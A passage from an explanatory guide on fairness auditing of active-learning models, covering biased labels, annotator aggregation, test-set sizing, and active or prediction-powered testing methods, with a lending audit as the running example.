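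To count label errors, an auditor can draw borrowers at random within each group and have an expert repeat their checks more carefully. If the second check contradicts 5 of 100 labels in group A and 15 of 100 in group B, the difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 50 borrowers per group, the standard error would be 6 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. Repeating a check doesn't help if the label is a poor proxy, because the expert would only measure the same proxy again.

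### Active learning with biased labels

Li and colleagues tested five query rules: FAL, random sampling from the worse-served group, uncertainty sampling from that group, ordinary uncertainty sampling and random selection. Both group-based rules also drew some queries from the whole pool. They trained all the models on biased labels, then evaluated them on both the biased labels and better ones.

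On the Adult dataset, Li and colleagues treated income as a biased proxy for something like economic contribution. About a third of men and a tenth of women earned more than $50,000. To simulate true labels, they relabeled randomly chosen low-earning women as positive until the positive rate for women matched the rate for men. They started with five men and five women, queried one person at a time up to a budget of 200, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits.

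With FAL, the recorded labels showed higher accuracy for women than for men, and the gap shrank as more labels arrived. Measured against the simulated true labels, accuracy was lower for women and the gap grew. The rounded income figures show how this can happen:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High income, recorded labels | 33% | 10% |
| Positive, true labels | 33% | 33% |
| **Model that predicts low income for everyone** | | |
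| Accuracy on recorded labels | 67% | 90% |
| Accuracy on true labels | 67% | 67% |
| **Model that matches the recorded labels perfectly** | | |
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on true labels | 100% | 77% |

A model that began by predicting low income for everyone and then learned to match the records would open a 23-point gap while appearing to close one of the same size. It would also recognise all the men with positive true labels but only 30% of such women. This could happen with any query rule that helps a model learn the recorded labels, and Li and colleagues report a similar pattern for the other four rules.

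The simulation doesn't show that better labels would have made the model fair. The labels were changed at random, so a low-earning woman's features don't indicate whether she is one of the 26% whose label changed. Even a model trained on the true labels would probably miss most of these women.

The other experiment used real annotations of 1,471 Twitter posts, each labelled by about ten crowd workers. For each post, Li and colleagues kept the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between African American English and other posts. The better labels came from an earlier majority vote by people told to consider context instead of looking for particular words. They started with ten posts and added ten more in each of 60 rounds. With uncertainty sampling, the accuracy gap shrank towards zero on the biased labels but grew on the better ones. The choice of workers makes this a worst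 case, and the majority vote may also contain some bias.

In both experiments, biased labels also made the wrong group look disadvantaged. On Adult, men appeared worse served than women. A rule that samples from the worst-served group would then send extra queries to the group the model already served better. FAL has a similar weakness because it is designed to reduce a gap regardless of which group is really at a disadvantage.

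Biased labels could also lead a lender to pick the least fair query rule if it tests the rules on its old loans. Uncertainty sampling had the smallest accuracy gap of the five rules on the biased labels in both experiments, but the largest on the better labels.

An audit should at least report which group a gap favours. For this reason, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) keeps the sign of the gap between every pair of groups. A gap in a surprising direction, such as one that seems to favour a historically disadvantaged group, is a good reason to recheck the labels.

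### Combining several annotators' labels

Taking a majority vote over several labels for each example reduces independent mistakes, but it can amplify a prejudice the annotators share. In the invented example below, all the comments are harmless, and each annotator decides independently whether to flag each one as offensive.

| Chance that one annotator flags a comment: dialect, other | Gap with one annotator | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
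|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 10% | 20 points | 15 points | 5 points |
| 60%, 40% | 20 points | 37 points | 57 points |

Voting reduces the gap if most annotators judge both kinds of comment correctly, but if most wrongly flag the dialect, adding votes makes that error more likely.

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the demographic parity gap in majority-vote labels approaches the gap in the true labels as the number of annotators grows, provided that enough annotators are competent. If competent annotators are right at least 80% of the time and the others could always be wrong, the proof requires more than 62.5% of annotators to be competent. If the competent ones are right only 60% of the time, it requires more than 83%. In a simulation where most annotators were competent, majority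 voting still amplified the gap when there were fewer than 15 annotators.

The FairCrowd algorithm limits the demographic parity gap in the combined labels. It estimates the probability that each label should be positive, then moves the cut-off for a positive label away from 50% by different amounts in the two groups. If the groups make up 60% and 40% of the data, the cut-offs might be 55% for the larger group and 42.5% for the smaller one. When many examples fall exactly on a cut-off, FairCrowd assigns some of their labels at random.

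Singer and colleagues tested the method on crowd predictions for 1,000 COMPAS defendants and on two sets of online comments. For a given limit on the gap, the method generally had a higher F1 score than an earlier method that flips labels, especially when the limit was tight. On the COMPAS predictions, it could make the majority-vote labels much more equal with little change in F1.

However, demographic parity is a risky standard for labels. If the groups' true rates differ, forcing the recorded rates to match introduces errors. Singer and colleagues chose it partly because it doesn't require the true labels. FairCrowd makes more sense when there is good reason to believe the rates are equal, or when parity itself is the goal.

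Extra annotators also use up the budget. If each of the consultancy's 500 checks were one expert's opinion, five opinions per borrower would cover only 100 borrowers. The consultancy would probably do better to get several opinions on a small random sample first, to see whether experts disagree more about one group.

### A random test set with enough people from each group

The test set should be a random sample from each group, drawn before the first query. The lender shouldn't use these people for training, calibration or choosing a query rule. Queried borrowers are unsuitable for an ordinary test, just as they are for calibration, and the algorithm may have chosen harder cases in one group than in the other.

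The precision of the measured gap depends mainly on the smaller group. If the model's accuracy is p in both groups, the 95% margin of error for the accuracy gap is about

$$1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac1{n_A}+\frac1{n_B}\right)},$$

where n is the number of test labels in each group. The table gives the margins at 85% accuracy with 1,000 test labels. The last column assumes that half the people in each group repaid and that the model recognises 85% of them.

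| Test labels in A and B | Accuracy gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 940 and 60 | ±9.3 points | ±13.2 points |
| 900 and 100 | ±7.4 points | ±10.4 points |
| 500 and 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.3 points |

With 900 labels for one group and 100 for the other, a measured accuracy gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance. With 500 labels for each group, the same gap would be statistically significant. Reducing the margin of error on the gap to 2 points would take about 2,450 labels per group.

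An even split no longer represents the population, so the lender has to weight each group's accuracy by its share of borrowers when it reports overall accuracy. If the model is 88% accurate for group A and 75% for group B, and B makes up 10% of borrowers, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 75 = 86.7%, not the unweighted 81.5%.

The formula also fails for very small groups. If the model is right about all ten test borrowers in a group, the usual standard error is zero, even though a model with 74% accuracy would get all ten right about one time in 20. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that fairness estimates for small groups can vary widely even when the data set is large, and that combining attributes such as race and sex makes the problem worse. It uses a Bayesian model to give valid uncertainty bounds for these groups.

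The consultancy has only 500 checks, so it can't collect 1,000 test labels. If it used 100 of them for testing, 50 in each group, the margin of error on the accuracy gap between groups would be 14 points at 85% accuracy. It could detect a severe gap but couldn't rule out a moderate one.

### Getting more from random test labels

Data on people without labels can also make the audit more precise. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) use a small random sample of labeled people to estimate how predictions relate to outcomes in each group, then apply that relationship to the rest of the group.

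In a simplified version, suppose the consultancy has 50 test borrowers from group B:

| Prediction | Test borrowers | Correct | Share of all group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | 20 | 18 (90%) | 60% |
| Default | 30 | 21 (70%) | 40% |

The model is right about 39 of the 50, or 78%. But the sample happens to contain too many predicted defaults, which the model gets wrong more often. Weighting the accuracy for each type of prediction by its known share of the whole group gives an estimate of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82%.

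The full method, Infairness, fills in the missing outcomes with a second model that uses the first model's exact scores and other features. It remains reliable in large samples even if this second model has the wrong form. In audits of health records and medical images, it cut the variance by about half, equivalent to doubling the number of labels. A similar improvement would reduce the consultancy's margin from 14 points to about 10. Gao and Gronsbell assume that the labels come from a random sample, so the consultancy couldn't simply add its queried borrowers.

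### Choosing test labels actively

*Active testing* chooses which test cases to label to make the estimate of the model's performance more precise, though the gain is expected rather than guaranteed. It uses the same kind of lottery and weights as calibration on queried labels, so a lender can concentrate on difficult cases without making the model look worse than it is.

Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of the 200 harder cases in a pool of borrowers and 5% of the 800 easier ones, for a true error rate of 12%. If the lender knew these rates, the most precise sampling rule would draw about 41 of 100 test labels from the harder cases and 59 from the easier ones. It might find 16 errors among the 41 and 3 among the 59, a raw error rate of 19%. Weighting each harder case by 0.48 and each easier case by 1.37 brings the estimate to 11.8%. The standard error would be 2.8 points, compared with 3.2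 for random selection.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, improve such estimates with a second model that predicts everyone's label. Their method, PPAT, estimates the tested model's average loss as

$$\hat R=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\big[\ell_m-\lambda(\tilde\ell_m-\tilde R)\big].$$

M is the number of test labels, v is a person's weight and ℓ is the tested model's actual loss on that person. The loss with a tilde is the tested model's loss if the second model's prediction were the true label, and the final term is the average of these predicted losses over the whole pool. If the sample contains people with unusually high predicted losses, the correction lowers the estimate. The correction is zero on average for any fixed λ, so a bad second model doesn't bias the result but can make it less precise. PPAT also prioritizes people for whom the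 expression in brackets is likely to be far from zero.

The confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation that becomes accurate as the number of labels grows. They also require everyone to have a minimum chance of selection, which PPAT ensures by mixing in random sampling. In tests with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions, the intervals reached the intended 90% coverage on four representative data sets. PPAT usually estimated the average loss more accurately than random selection did. Standard active testing did worse than random selection on two image data sets, probably because it predicted the model's losses poorly.

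Misjudging which cases are difficult would matter a great deal in a fairness audit. If the model in the example were wrong about 30% of the supposedly easier borrowers, the standard error would be 5.1 points with active selection and 4.7 with random selection. The estimate would still be right on average, but least precise when the model was making many confident errors. A misleading shortcut could cause such errors in one group.

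In their main experiments, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues estimated average loss over the whole pool, not gaps between groups. They note that PPAT can run separately within fixed subsets, so a lender could estimate the gap between two groups by running it in each and subtracting the results. But the intervals might be unreliable with only 50 labels per group.

Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, do compare groups. Their method starts with a model's predictions for everyone and uses labels to correct them. The estimated average outcome in group g is

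$$\hat\mu_g=\frac1{N_g}\sum_{i\in g}\left[f_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-f_i)\right],$$

where N is the size of the group, f is the prediction, y is the true outcome and π is the person's chance of selection for labelling. ξ is 1 for people with labels and 0 for everyone else. A person with a 20% chance of selection stands in for five similar people, so their prediction error counts five times.

OPAL sets each sample's chance of being selected for labelling to minimise the variance of the comparison between groups. These chances vary smoothly with the model's uncertainty, which limits the influence of any one bad uncertainty estimate. On 19,596 chest X-rays, OPAL estimated how the odds of an enlarged heart differed between patients under and over 40. Its intervals were nearly as precise as those from three times as many labels on randomly chosen X-rays, used without the model's predictions.

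The gains were smaller in the other tests. With 932 breast cancer samples, OPAL still improved the comparison between Black and white patients, even though the classifier missed many positive cases. Choosing samples to label in simple proportion to uncertainty barely helped there. On protein data, both active methods sometimes had less than 90% coverage with fewer than 500 labels.

These experiments compared outcomes, such as how common a disease was, rather than a model's accuracy. OPAL's mathematics also applies to accuracy gaps if each person's outcome is whether the tested model was right about them. When the groups are equally hard to predict, minimising the variance then splits the labels evenly, as in the precision table. Ma and Candès did not test this use.

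*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested active selection for estimating performance gaps between groups. The researchers trained a hate speech detector on deliberately corrupted labels, so that it ranked comments much less accurately when they targeted marginalised groups. Active auditing needed substantially fewer queries than passive methods, and its error over the whole audit was about a quarter to a third as large. But the gaps were large by design, so the result may not hold for smaller ones.

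A lender can also look for people the model serves badly outside the groups it already knows. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) suggests retraining a second model after each batch of test labels to predict which people the audited model does badly on, then testing more people like them. Its statistical guarantees still hold under this search, whereas an ordinary confidence interval would not be valid because the auditor would be choosing the group after seeing some of the model's errors on it.

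### Repeated runs and changes in set-up

A test set shows how one finished model performs, but not whether the query rule would produce a similar model next time. The replay on old data can test this, but only with enough runs, because fairness gaps vary a lot between runs. If the gap has a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 for 20 runs.

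Testing both models on the same people makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each model predicts correctly for 85% of group B, and for 10% of the group only one of them is right. With 100 test borrowers from the group, the difference between the models' accuracies has a standard error of 3.2 points. If each model had its own test set of 100, the standard error would be 5 points.

Conclusions can also change with the model, the batch size or even the software. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran about 4.6 million combinations of settings in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*. These combinations covered 92 data sets, 28 implementations of query rules, six batch sizes and three types of model, with 100 combinations of test split and seed set for each data set.

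Only margin-based rules beat random selection overall. No rule did well on every data set, and on most data sets the rules differed by less than one percentage point. Different implementations of the same rule could also behave differently, and results from two versions of a rule called QUIRE had a correlation of only 0.45. So a lender should run its replay with the same software it will use for the real queries.

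Gonsior and colleagues then checked how well smaller experiments reproduced the full ranking of the rules. With fewer than about 2,000 randomly chosen combinations, the rankings often differed. From about 4,000, the correlation with the full ranking was almost always at least 0.8. Some of the differences probably come from missing comparisons, because 2,000 runs can't cover all 2,576 pairs of data set and query rule. A lender comparing two rules on its own data doesn't need thousands of runs.

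The finding is more worrying for research on fair active learning. The main experiments by Li and colleagues total 100 runs, covering two data sets, five query rules and ten splits. Many of the fair selection methods have also been tested on only a few data sets and with one batch size. The grid study did not measure fairness, so it can't show how often conclusions about group gaps would change. Those conclusions are probably less stable than conclusions about overall accuracy, because each group has fewer test labels.

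Gonsior and colleagues found that seed sets had little effect on the overall ranking of the rules, but averaging over 92 data sets hides much of the variation within each. In Phillips and colleagues' recidivism experiment, the seed set had a lasting effect on uncertainty bias. A lender should therefore vary the seed set and try at least two batch sizes, one very small and one larger, as Gonsior and colleagues recommend. If the preferred query rule changes with the batch size, the lender has little reason to expect it to beat random selection on new borrowers.
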